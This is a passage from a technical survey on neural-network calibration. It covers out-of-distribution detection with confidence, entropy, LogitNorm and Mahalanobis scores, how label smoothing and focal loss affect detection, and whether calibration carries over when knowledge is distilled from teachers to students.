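A better ranking also doesn't determine where to set the threshold after a shift. The coverages for corrupted images are the highest at which the ResNet-50 could regain its clean accuracy, and finding them requires labels for the corrupted images. A threshold chosen to give a 2% error rate on clean images may let through many more errors on corrupted ones, even if the score still ranks most right predictions above wrong ones.

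## Detecting inputs from outside the training classes

Error ranking concerns inputs that belong to one of the training classes. An OOD input, such as a house number shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, belongs to none of them, so the system should flag it instead of classifying it.

### A threshold on confidence or entropy

The simplest detector uses only the classifier's output. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses the largest softmax probability as the score. Inputs that score below a chosen threshold count as out-of-distribution (OOD).

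Entropy is a common alternative, with high values counting as OOD. It also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose a ten-class network gives its top class 0.6. If one other class gets the remaining 0.4, as might happen with a cat that looks like a dog, the entropy is 0.67. If the other nine classes share the 0.4 equally, the entropy is 1.55. Confidence is the same in both cases, but the higher entropy makes the second input more likely to be flagged as OOD.

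As with error ranking, a calibration loss that lowers every confidence may not improve detection, which gets better only if the order of the scores changes. Suppose known images get confidences from 0.90 to 1.00 and OOD inputs get 0.80 to 0.96. If a new loss lowers every confidence by 0.10, lowering the threshold from 0.96 to 0.86 gives the same decisions as before. Leaving the threshold at 0.96 would reject every OOD input, but also every known image.

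### CIFAR-10 against house numbers

Mukhoti and colleagues tested detection with networks trained on CIFAR-10, using SVHN house-number images as OOD inputs and entropy as the score. Tao and colleagues later ran the same test on two other architectures. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for separating the two datasets before temperature scaling.

| Training loss | ResNet-110 | Wide-ResNet | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
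|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.7 | 96.8 | 94.3 | 84.4 |
| Label smoothing, 0.05 | 68.7 | 84.6 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| MMCE | 85.3 | 97.4 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| Brier score | 94.8 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 94.7 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 3$ | 96.7 | 98.2 | not tested | not tested |
| FLSD-53 | 90.8 | 98.3 | 92.5 | 89.6 |
| Inverse focal loss | not tested | not tested | 92.4 | 74.1 |
| Dual Focal Loss | not tested | not tested | 94.3 | 93.8 |

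The ranking of the losses depends heavily on the architecture. Focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ beats cross-entropy by 35 points on the ResNet-110, but by only 1.4 points on the Wide-ResNet. FLSD-53, which varies $\gamma$ between examples, is 5 points better than cross-entropy on the DenseNet and 2 points worse on the ResNet-50. Label smoothing beats cross-entropy on the ResNet-110 but is 6 to 15 points worse on the other three networks.

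Much of focal loss's apparent advantage comes from cross-entropy's AUROC of only 61.7% on the ResNet-110. Low accuracy doesn't explain that result, because the network classified 95.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, only a point less than the Wide-ResNet. The two versions of focal loss also differ by 6 points of AUROC on the ResNet-110, although they are similar losses and gave similar ECEs. The published tables don't show how much AUROC varies between training runs, so differences of a few points may be noise.

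Of the losses tested on all four networks, the Brier loss was the most consistent, with AUROCs between 93.6% and 94.8%. Inverse focal loss, which raises confidence, had an AUROC 10 points lower than cross-entropy on the DenseNet, so high confidence does not guarantee good detection.

Temperature scaling directly tests the effect of lowering confidence without retraining. Dividing the ResNet-110's logits by 2.8 lowered the cross-entropy model's AUROC from 61.7% to 59.7%. On the Wide-ResNet, a temperature of 2.2 raised it from 96.8% to 97.6%. Temperature scaling spreads out the probabilities on house numbers, as Ovadia and colleagues found, but it also spreads out those on images from the training classes.

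In the later table, temperature scaling lowers the AUROC of the ResNet-50 trained with MMCE from 85.2% to 64.8%. This may be an error in the table, since no other network in either study changed by more than about 6 points.

### Corrupted images counted as OOD

Both papers also treat CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise at the highest severity as OOD, although these images still belong to the training classes. The table gives AUROC in percent before temperature scaling.

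| Training loss | ResNet-110 | Wide-ResNet | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.5 | 81.1 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| Label smoothing, 0.05 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 72.0 | 73.7 |
| Brier score | 84.1 | 85.0 | 90.2 | 87.4 |
| FLSD-53 | 85.1 | 87.1 | 89.5 | 89.5 |

On all four networks, FLSD-53 does better than cross-entropy and label smoothing does worse. These results are more consistent than those with house numbers, but they measure only how well entropy separates noisy images from clean ones.

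A network's confidence can separate two kinds of input perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If the network gives every clean image a confidence of 0.95 and every noisy image 0.90, the AUROC of its confidence is 100%, but if half its answers on the noisy images are wrong, its confidence on them is 40 percentage points too high.

Good calibration may lower the AUROC. A network that still recognises some noisy images reliably should give them high confidence, which makes them harder to tell from clean ones. These results therefore can't replace measurements of ECE on corrupted images.

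### Why label smoothing can hurt detection

*Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Cheon, 2020) measures OOD detection at different strengths of label smoothing. Lee and Cheon trained Wide-ResNets on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested each on several OOD datasets, including handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and photographs of scenes. Smoothing lowered AUROC at every strength, and stronger smoothing lowered it more. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, AUROC dropped sharply once smoothing passed the strength that gave the best ECE.

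They explain this by comparing smoothing with outlier exposure, a method that trains a network on some OOD examples and gives those examples uniform targets. Its loss is

$$H(y, p_{\text{known}}) + \lambda H(u, p_{\text{OOD}})$$

where $H(a,b)$ is the cross-entropy between a target $a$ and a prediction $b$, $y$ is the one-hot label, and $u$ is the uniform distribution. The smoothed loss is

$$(1-\alpha)H(y, p_{\text{known}}) + \alpha H(u, p_{\text{known}})$$

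Both losses pull predictions towards uniform, but label smoothing does so on the known images. In this sense, it partly treats them as OOD.

With ten classes and label smoothing of 0.1, the loss-minimizing prediction for a training image still has a confidence of 0.91, far above the 0.10 of a uniform prediction. Detection gets worse only if out-of-distribution inputs also get confidences close to 0.91.

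Changes in the logits may explain this. Cross-entropy can give clear examples a much larger logit gap than doubtful ones, while label smoothing pulls the gap for clear examples back towards about 4.5. Because training includes no OOD examples, label smoothing does not train the model to reduce their gaps by a corresponding amount.

For example, suppose a detector uses the gap as its score, and the gap is normally distributed within each group.

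| Training | Known images, mean gap (standard deviation) | OOD inputs, mean gap (standard deviation) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12 (3) | 6 (3) | 92% |
| Every gap halved | 6 (1.5) | 3 (1.5) | 92% |
| Known images held near 4.5 | 4.5 (0.5) | 4.0 (0.7) | 72% |

Halving every gap lowers confidence without changing the AUROC. In the third row, most of the difference between the known images and the OOD inputs is gone, and what remains is small compared with the spread.

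Label smoothing may also make OOD inputs harder to detect by removing some of the information in feature norms, the lengths of the activation vectors in the layer before the logits. Bahavan and colleagues, whose FedLAS method uses feature norms as a proxy for confidence, cite evidence that they can also help separate known from OOD inputs. Smoothing penalises large logit gaps, which removes a reason for the network to produce especially long vectors for clear examples.

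Müller, Kornblith and Hinton found that label smoothing also gathers the features of each class into a tight cluster, which leaves less difference between typical and unusual members of the class. This could make OOD inputs easier or harder to detect. An input that falls between clusters is easy to recognise by its distance from them, but one that falls inside a cluster looks like an ordinary member of the class.

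Lee and Cheon didn't measure logits, feature norms or the spread of each class, so their results don't establish which of these mechanisms causes the damage. Focal loss avoids one possible cause because it slows the growth of the correct logit without lowering it. That may explain why it usually did better than label smoothing in the earlier tests.

### Soft targets that improve detection

Soft targets don't always harm detection. Lee and Cheon also fine-tuned a Wide-ResNet with outlier exposure, using Tiny-ImageNet as the source of out-of-distribution images. They then trained new networks on known images only, using targets that mixed the labels with the fine-tuned network's predictions.

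| OOD test set | Exposed network, AUROC (%) | New Wide-ResNet (%) | New DenseNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 84.3 | 91.0 | 93.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 95.2 | 96.0 | 96.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 94.2 | 94.5 | 94.2 |

The new networks detected out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs at least as well as the first network, even though only the first had trained on OOD images. Unlike the targets in uniform label smoothing, their training targets gave different probabilities to different wrong classes for each image. The method still needs OOD images to train the first network.

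In the same experiments, outlier exposure improved detection but raised ECE from 3.9% to 4.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 12.1% to 14.8% on CIFAR-100. The new networks had lower ECEs than the original networks, at 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 10.6% on CIFAR-100, and about the same accuracy.

### LogitNorm

LogitNorm, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022, tackles overconfidence on OOD inputs by stopping the loss from rewarding larger logits. During training, it divides the logits by their norm before applying softmax and cross-entropy:

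$$-\log \frac{e^{z_y/(\tau \|z\|)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/(\tau \|z\|)}}, \qquad \|z\| = \sqrt{\sum_k z_k^2}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets the scale of the normalized logits. Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 have a norm of 2.24, so dividing by the norm gives 0.89, 0.45 and 0.04. Doubling the logits also doubles the norm, so the result is the same. A network therefore can't reduce this loss by scaling up all the logits by the same factor, as it can with cross-entropy. It has to change their proportions instead.

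This differs from label smoothing, which sets a preferred gap between the logits. With LogitNorm, the normalised gap between the correct logit and all the others can be at most

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{K}{K-1}}$$

For ten classes and $\tau = 0.04$, the limit is about 26, which allows a training confidence of almost exactly 1. At $\tau = 1$, the limit is 1.05, and the confidence can't exceed 0.24. With a small $\tau$, the loss therefore removes the incentive to enlarge the logits and doesn't force the targets to be soft.

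At test time, the detector uses the original logits, including their norm. OOD inputs get lower confidence if they produce shorter logit vectors than images from the training classes do, but the loss doesn't enforce this. The loss also doesn't train the confidence of the original logits to match accuracy, so a user who needs calibrated probabilities should still fit a temperature. Normalising the logits only after training is a different method, because it leaves the network unchanged.

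Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, discuss related methods that normalise features during training and then use their length before normalisation to detect OOD inputs. They caution that the observation behind such scores, that OOD inputs have shorter feature vectors, comes mostly from simple, heavily trained networks and doesn't hold in general. Their evidence comes from networks with ordinary training, so it doesn't rule out that LogitNorm creates the difference in length it relies on.

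### Modern training recipes and detectors

Newer benchmarks cover many more detectors than confidence and entropy. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, nearly all with different methods. Their eight out-of-distribution datasets ranged from objects resembling the training classes to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

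The table shows five of the networks. MixUp blends pairs of images and their labels, while CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels to match. TorchVision 2 is a training recipe that combines MixUp and CutMix with label smoothing and other techniques, and timm D is another modern recipe. The AUROCs are averages over all detectors and OOD datasets.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Mean AUROC (%) |
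|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 3.5 | 88.9 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 20.4 | 84.1 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 18.8 | 79.7 |
| timm D | 80.0 | 3.0 | 83.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 41.3 | 74.3 |

TorchVision 2 produced the most accurate of the 56 networks but one of the worst at detection. That network was also very underconfident. Its ECE was 41 points, and overconfidence can't contribute more than the error rate of 19.1%, so at least 22 points must come from underconfidence. Very low confidence on known images didn't make OOD inputs easier to detect. Good calibration wasn't enough for good detection either, since timm D had a slightly lower ECE than ordinary training but an AUROC 5 points lower.

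Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation, as in MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2, compressed the features and narrowed the range of the largest logits, which increased the overlap between known and out-of-distribution inputs. Performance dropped more for detectors based on the network's output than for those based on distances or statistics of the features. This agrees with the proposed explanation for label smoothing, but the benchmark can't show how much label smoothing or focal loss contributes, because none of the 56 networks isolates the effect of either.

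A training loss that works well with one detector may work poorly with another. In one analysis of variation in AUROC, the particular pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation, the network alone for 10%, and the detector alone for 7%. The type of OOD data accounted for 34%.

Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, compared training losses more directly, using ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, with five runs each. Besides cross-entropy, they tested three losses:

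- Triplet loss brings the features of images from the same class together and pushes those from different classes apart.
- Prototype loss brings each image's features close to a central point for its class.
- Average precision loss trains the network to rank members of a class above non-members.

Cross-entropy gave the most consistent detection overall, both for OOD inputs similar to the known classes and for very different ones. Each network used a score suited to its loss, so the results reflect the choice of score as well as the loss. For example, triplet loss used the distance to the nearest training image in feature space, while cross-entropy used confidence or entropy. Genç and colleagues deliberately left out variants of cross-entropy such as focal loss.

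These two benchmarks therefore provide some indirect support for the evidence that label smoothing performs poorly, but they don't test the older results for focal loss. Neither includes LogitNorm. Cross-entropy's consistent results also suggest that its AUROC of 61.7% on the ResNet-110 was unusual, which is another reason not to rely on that comparison.

### Detectors that use features

Hard known images are difficult to distinguish from OOD inputs with a confidence threshold. Krumpl and colleagues measured this by splitting the known images into those a network classified correctly and those it got wrong. They compared confidence with two other scores. KNN measures the distance to nearby training images in feature space, and GRAM compares statistics of the activations at many layers with those from training. The table gives AUROC in percent across the 56 networks.

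| Score | Right vs wrong known images | Right known images vs OOD | Wrong known images vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| KNN | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

Confidence is the best of the three at finding errors but by far the worst at separating misclassified known images from OOD inputs. GRAM can't find errors at all, but it separates OOD inputs from known images equally well whether or not the network classified those images correctly. A training loss that improves error ranking by lowering confidence on hard images may therefore make those images look more like OOD inputs. A system that needs to detect both errors and OOD inputs can use confidence for the first and a separate feature-based score for the second.

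Feature-based detectors still depend on training. A popular one uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features $\phi$ are from the mean $\mu_c$ of each class, relative to the usual spread of the features:

$$\min_c\, (\phi-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\phi-\mu_c)$$

A large distance from every class indicates an OOD input. The method uses a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, so it assumes that features vary in the same way within every class.

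Müller and Hein found that many ImageNet networks violate this assumption. In a SwinV2 network, feature norms varied much more within and between classes than the method allows for, and inputs with short feature vectors got small distances whether or not they belonged to a training class. The detector therefore missed some very easy cases, such as single-color images, which produce weak activations.

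To fix this, they divide each feature vector by its norm before calculating the means, covariance and distances. They tested the method on 44 public networks. For each network, they set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of known images, then measured the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepted.

| Detector | Wrongly accepted, SwinV2 (%) | Wrongly accepted, average of 44 networks (%) |
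|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 41.6 | 42.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance, normalised features | 26.7 | 34.9 |

Normalisation helped on all but three of the networks. On one Vision Transformer whose feature norms were already regular, it raised the share of wrongly accepted inputs from 25.7% to 28.3%. These results show that poor detection can come partly from the detector's assumptions, which a user can correct without retraining the network. They don't show which loss produces the best features for detection, because the 44 networks also differ in architecture and pretraining.

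## Teaching smaller models

Large classifiers are often too slow or expensive to run, so developers train a smaller network, the student, to copy a larger one, the teacher. In this process, called distillation, the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each training example. Training the teacher with a calibration loss changes those probabilities, so it can also change what the student learns.

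### What the wrong classes add

A hard label gives only the correct class for a photograph, such as "cat". A teacher model might also give "dog" a probability a thousand times higher than "lorry", from which the student can learn that cats look more like dogs than like lorries. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that when training data are scarce, replacing the teacher's probabilities with hard labels removes the benefit of distillation.

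The usual loss combines the label with the teacher's prediction:

$$(1-\beta)\,H(y, p) + \beta\, T^2 H\big(p^{\text{teacher}}(T),\, p(T)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy between a target and a prediction, $y$ is the one-hot label, $p$ is the student's prediction, and $\beta$ sets the teacher's weight in the loss. $p(T)$ is the prediction after temperature scaling with temperature $T$, which makes the wrong classes' probabilities large enough to affect the loss. This scaling also multiplies the gradients by about $1/T^2$, and the factor $T^2$ compensates for that.

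Suppose a teacher trained without label smoothing gives a cat photograph logits of 10 for cat, 5 for dog and −2 for lorry. A second teacher, trained with label smoothing of 0.1, fits its smoothed targets exactly.

| Teacher | $T$ | Cat | Dog | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000006 |
| Plain | 4 | 0.748 | 0.214 | 0.037 |
| Smoothed | 1 | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Smoothed | 4 | 0.535 | 0.233 | 0.233 |

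At a temperature of 4, the plain teacher's probabilities clearly show that "dog" is a plausible mistake and "lorry" is not. The smoothed teacher gives them equal probabilities at every temperature, so the student learns nothing that it couldn't have learned from smoothed labels without a teacher. Real networks don't fit smoothed targets exactly, and researchers disagree about how much the remaining damage matters.

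### Tight clusters and worse students

Müller and colleagues explained this damage geometrically in 2019. The last layer has a vector of weights $w_k$ for each class, which acts as a template. The squared distance from an image's activations $x$ to that template is

$$\|x-w_k\|^2 = x^\top x - 2x^\top w_k + w_k^\top w_k$$

The first term is the same for every class and the last is usually almost the same, so a higher logit $x^\top w_k$ means the image lies closer to the template for class $k$. Label smoothing favours equal logits for all the wrong classes, and therefore favours placing the image at an equal distance from each of their templates.

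In plots of three classes at a time, label smoothing shrank each class's broad cluster of training images into a tight one, and the three clusters sat at the corners of a regular triangle. On ImageNet, the activations of a network trained without smoothing varied continuously between poodles and tench, a kind of fish, so they could indicate how much a particular poodle resembled a tench, but smoothing almost erased this information.

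Müller and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the difference of two logits and the identity of the training image. They used 600 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and dogs, with random crops and flips as the source of noise. The mutual information would be $\ln 600$, or 6.4, if every image could be identified from the difference, and $\ln 2$, or 0.69, if only the class could be. The estimate rose quickly early in training and then fell, especially with smoothing. Late in training it was only slightly above 0.69.

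The problem first appeared on MNIST. A teacher trained with dropout had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing instead was more accurate, at 0.59%, but its student was worse, at 0.91%. The students differ by only 17 errors on 10,000 test digits, and the teachers differ in dropout as well as smoothing, so this result is suggestive at best.

Müller and colleagues ran a more thorough experiment on CIFAR-10. They distilled a ResNet-56 into AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, using five random seeds and only the teacher's predictions as targets. Label smoothing improved the teacher's accuracy up to a strength of 0.6. When the teacher was trained without smoothing, its students, distilled at temperatures from 1 to 16, all beat AlexNets trained directly on smoothed labels. Students of the smoothed teachers did no better than the directly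 trained AlexNets, and sometimes did worse.

### Smoothed teachers that work

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared teachers trained with and without smoothing, distilling at a temperature of 1 and ignoring the true labels in the image experiments. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, first without and then with teacher smoothing. CUB is a dataset of 200 bird species.

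| Dataset | ResNet-50 teacher | ResNet-18 student | ResNet-50 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.06 → 76.13 | 71.43 → 71.82 | 76.33 → 77.05 |
| CUB | 79.93 → 81.50 | 77.12 → 78.38 | 80.91 → 82.36 |

The gains on CUB could simply reflect a better teacher. The ImageNet result is stronger evidence because the two teachers were almost equally accurate, yet the smoothed one produced better students. Smoothed teachers also gave a higher score in German-to-English translation and a slightly more accurate student with binary weights and activations (63.11% against 63.00%).

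Shen and colleagues accept that label smoothing erases information, but argue that most of it concerns classes that are easy to tell apart. A student model doesn't need information about how much a poodle resembles a fish. Tighter clusters also increase the distance between similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles, which are hard to separate.

One measure of the erasure is how much the teacher's probabilities vary within each class. For a ResNet-50, smoothing lowered this variance only from 0.322 to 0.311. But the measure squares differences in probability, so it is barely affected by changes among the tiny probabilities of the wrong classes, which contain the disputed information.

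### Temperature as the explanation

*Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues, 2022) varied the temperature as well as the smoothing. All the teachers were ResNet-50s, and the students again learned only from the teacher's predictions. Each cell gives the student's accuracy in percent, first with a teacher trained without label smoothing and then with one trained with smoothing of 0.1.

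| Student | $T=1$ | $T=2$ | $T=3$ | $T=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 71.5 / 71.6 | 71.3 / 68.4 | 69.6 / 66.6 | 66.2 / 65.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.5 / 77.0 | 76.2 / 76.1 | 75.4 / 75.8 | 74.3 / 74.6 |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 80.2 / 80.9 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 80.8 / 78.2 | 73.6 / 67.2 |
| CUB, ResNet-50 | 82.9 / 83.7 | 82.5 / 83.4 | 82.1 / 82.1 | 79.8 / 77.2 |
| CUB, MobileNet-V2 | 81.1 / 81.7 | 81.9 / 80.6 | 81.3 / 79.0 | 75.4 / 70.4 |

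At a temperature of 1, the smoothed teacher produced the better student in every row. This advantage usually disappeared at higher temperatures, where the smaller students often did clearly worse with the smoothed teacher. Chandrasegaran and colleagues therefore recommend distilling from smoothed teachers at a temperature of 1.

They attribute the drop to what they call systematic diffusion. Even a teacher trained with label smoothing gives similar classes slightly more probability than unrelated ones. A higher temperature enlarges those probabilities, which pulls the student's clusters for similar classes back together and undoes the separation that Shen and colleagues described. For ten ImageNet classes, they measured how far each cluster moved relative to others when the temperature rose from 1 to 3. On validation images, clusters of similar classes moved about 3% closer on average in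 the ResNet-18, which lost 5 points of accuracy, and 0.8% closer in the ResNet-50, which lost 1.2 points.

The softness of the targets may contribute too. With 1,000 classes, a teacher that fits its smoothed targets exactly gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 at a temperature of 1, but only 0.09 at 2 and 0.02 at 3. At these higher temperatures, most of the loss comes from the wrong classes. This would not affect a student that could copy every logit, because its logits are divided by the same temperature, but a small student has to fit some logits less accurately to fit others better. Chandrasegaran and colleagues argue that softness alone does not determine how well distillation works.

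Temperature explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Müller and colleagues' poor MNIST result fits this explanation because they matched the logits directly, which is equivalent to using a high temperature. But they also got a poor result on CIFAR-10, where they distilled the smoothed teachers at a temperature of 1, at which smoothing is supposed to be harmless.

One likely reason is that their CIFAR-10 teachers had almost perfect training accuracy, while ImageNet teachers still make many mistakes on their training images. A teacher that has memorised its training set and fits smoothed targets closely gives a student little information beyond the label. Müller and colleagues made a similar point about translation, where the teacher predicted only about 80% of training tokens correctly, and said it was unclear which kind of teacher would do better.

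The effect of smoothing also depends on how the teachers are compared. If each teacher in the table is used at its best temperature, smoothing the teacher changes the student's accuracy by less than 0.2 points for the three smaller students and raises it by 0.5 to 0.8 points for the ResNet-50s. A smoothed teacher is therefore not necessarily a bad one, but it offers little advantage for compressing a network.

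### Features that transfer less well

Information beyond the class label also matters when developers reuse a network for a new task. A common approach freezes the network and trains only a new linear classifier on the activations of its last hidden layer. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, tested this with nine losses, training eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each. They measured class separation as

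$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average distance within a class}}{\text{average distance overall}}$$

using cosine distance between activations. The table shows five of the losses. The food and car columns give the accuracy of linear classifiers on frozen features, and the last column gives average accuracy over eight datasets after fine-tuning the whole network.

| Loss | ImageNet (%) | $R^2$ | Food (%) | Cars (%) | Fine-tuned average (%) |
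|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.35 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 86.3 |
| Penalty on logit size | 77.7 | 0.60 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 86.2 |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8 | 0.52 | 66.3 | 45.4 | 85.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 85.1 |

All four alternatives improved ImageNet accuracy but made the frozen features worse for recognising foods and cars. Logit normalisation has the same form as LogitNorm. Cosine softmax calculates each logit from the angle between the features and the class weights.

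Kornblith and colleagues tested the role of separation by varying the training temperature of cosine softmax. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 increased ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6% and separation from 0.24 to 0.63, but reduced accuracy on cars from 62.9% to 38.6%. Changing the temperature alone thus reproduced the trade-off seen between losses.

Greater separation between classes can help when a new task uses the original classes, because the features have become specialised for them. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained the final classifier on 40,000 ImageNet images, features with more separation gave better accuracy. Label smoothing also helped slightly on a dataset of cat and dog breeds, most of which are ImageNet classes.

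Fine-tuning the whole network removed most of the differences. The losses mainly affected the last few layers, which fine-tuning also changes substantially. The drawback of label smoothing therefore matters most to people who keep the network frozen. Focal loss was not among the nine losses, so the study doesn't show whether it has the same effect.

### Teachers calibrated in other ways

A teacher trained without a calibration-oriented loss can be overconfident, but its ranking of the incorrect classes can still be useful to the student. Yang and Song (2021), in *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration*, suggested that overconfidence explains why larger teachers sometimes produce worse students. After they calibrated the teachers with a simple method, larger teachers produced better students.

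Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, compared 17 teachers on CIFAR-100. The teacher's calibration error accounted for 92% and 90% of the variation in accuracy for two student architectures, while the teacher's accuracy accounted for 68% and 56%. Their measure, adaptive calibration error, covers the probabilities of all classes and uses bins with equal numbers of predictions.

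Dividing the teacher's logits by 1.5 before ordinary distillation improved the student's accuracy in ten of eleven CIFAR-100 pairings, by 0.1 to 2.2 points, and lowered it by 0.2 points in the other. On ImageNet, a MobileNet student's accuracy rose from 68.6% to 71.6%.

But better calibration may not cause these gains. In one pairing, the change raised the teacher's adaptive calibration error from 0.081 to 0.131, yet the student's accuracy rose by about a point. Kim and colleagues also found that a somewhat underconfident teacher worked well, and suggest that it balances the one-hot labels, which act as extremely overconfident targets. Softer targets could therefore explain much of the improvement.

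Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisit the Essence of Distilling Knowledge Through Calibration*, also found that better-calibrated teachers produced better students. They attribute this to the KL divergence, which is sensitive to the size of the probabilities. When they replaced it with a loss based on ranking, large, poorly calibrated teachers produced better students than before. This suggests that an overconfident teacher's outputs still contain a useful ranking of the classes, which label smoothing can remove.

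Focal loss should do less of this kind of damage than label smoothing because it only rescales each example's cross-entropy gradient, so it never pulls the wrong classes towards equal probabilities. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) builds on this by training teachers with cross-entropy, focal loss and a reward for entropy. The reward applies only where the teacher is wrong or uncertain, so the teacher can stay confident on clear examples. Because the method combines three terms, its results don't isolate the effect of focal loss.

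Teachers that estimate uncertainty in other ways can also improve a student's accuracy. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) reports that a Bayesian teacher raised a student's accuracy by up to 3.18 points at a temperature of 1, although the teacher was only 0.26 points more accurate than an ordinary one.

### Whether calibration passes to the student

A student trained to match a well-calibrated teacher can still be poorly calibrated. The student usually makes more mistakes than its teacher, so if it copied the teacher's confidence exactly, it would be overconfident. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) similarly notes that the standard distillation loss transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration.

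Still, a better-calibrated teacher usually helps. The next table gives ECE in percent for two of the pairings Kim and colleagues tested, before and after they divided the teacher's logits by 1.5.

| Teacher and student | Teacher's ECE | Student's ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4, ShuffleNet-V1 | 9.3 → 2.9 | 16.9 → 8.7 |
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 (Wide-ResNets) | 11.2 → 3.0 | 11.1 → 3.6 |

Both students became better calibrated, but the ShuffleNet remained much more overconfident than its teacher. Kim and colleagues did not test these students against students with their own fitted temperatures, although fitting a temperature to each student would be a simpler way to reduce the error.

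*Calibration Transfer via Knowledge Distillation* (Hebbalaguppe, Baranwal and colleagues, 2024) compares calibrating a student directly with distilling it from a calibrated teacher. On CIFAR-100, the best distilled WRN-40-1 student had an ECE of 0.98%, against 11.16% with plain training and 7.61% when trained directly with AdaFocal. Its teacher had been trained with MDCA, which penalizes the gap between each class's average predicted probability and its frequency.

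Hebbalaguppe and colleagues found that the benefit of distillation depended on how they calibrated the teacher. When they used temperature scaling or label smoothing, distillation did no better than calibrating the student directly. Teachers trained with methods that adapt to each example, including AdaFocal and MDCA, produced well-calibrated students across a wide range of distillation temperatures. These results are the closest evidence on focal-type teachers. A small calibrated teacher also improved the calibration of a larger student.

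The proof that calibration transfers is weaker than the experiments. It covers two-class linear networks and shows only that the student's probabilities add up to the number of positive examples. A classifier that gives 0.9 to half the examples and 0.1 to the rest meets that condition even if both halves are 50% positive.

The teacher doesn't have to be calibrated, because much of the student's calibration can come from its own training. Mishra, Krishna and Mishra (2023), in *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, trained students on the teacher's predictions for ordinary images and on the labels of images mixed with MixUp or CutMix. In all six teacher-student pairings on CIFAR-100, the student was better calibrated than its teacher, and its ECE was up to five times lower than that of the same network trained alone. They also divided the distillation loss by the number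 of classes, which improved calibration but lowered accuracy until they added the mixed images.

*Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) likewise reports that, with MixUp, students kept the calibration of a well-calibrated ConvNeXt-Large teacher and were better calibrated than an overconfident ResNet-152 teacher. With a weaker ConvNeXt-Tiny teacher, students kept the calibration but hardly improved in accuracy.

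### Students on shifted data

Few studies measure a distilled student's calibration after a shift. Mishra and colleagues tested their students on CIFAR-100-C and report that the method was robust to corruption. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues used the same corrupted images in a supplementary test. Neither paper lists test data with a natural shift, such as images from a new hospital or camera. MixUp tends to lower confidence in general, which could partly explain a low ECE on corrupted images.

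The gap is wider for language models that act as agents, taking many steps to complete a task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how distillation can itself cause dataset shift. A student's small errors accumulate and lead it into situations that the teacher rarely met. A confidence estimate fitted to the teacher will be too high in situations that the teacher could handle but the student cannot. As of September 2026, few studies had tested whether calibration transfers to smaller agents.
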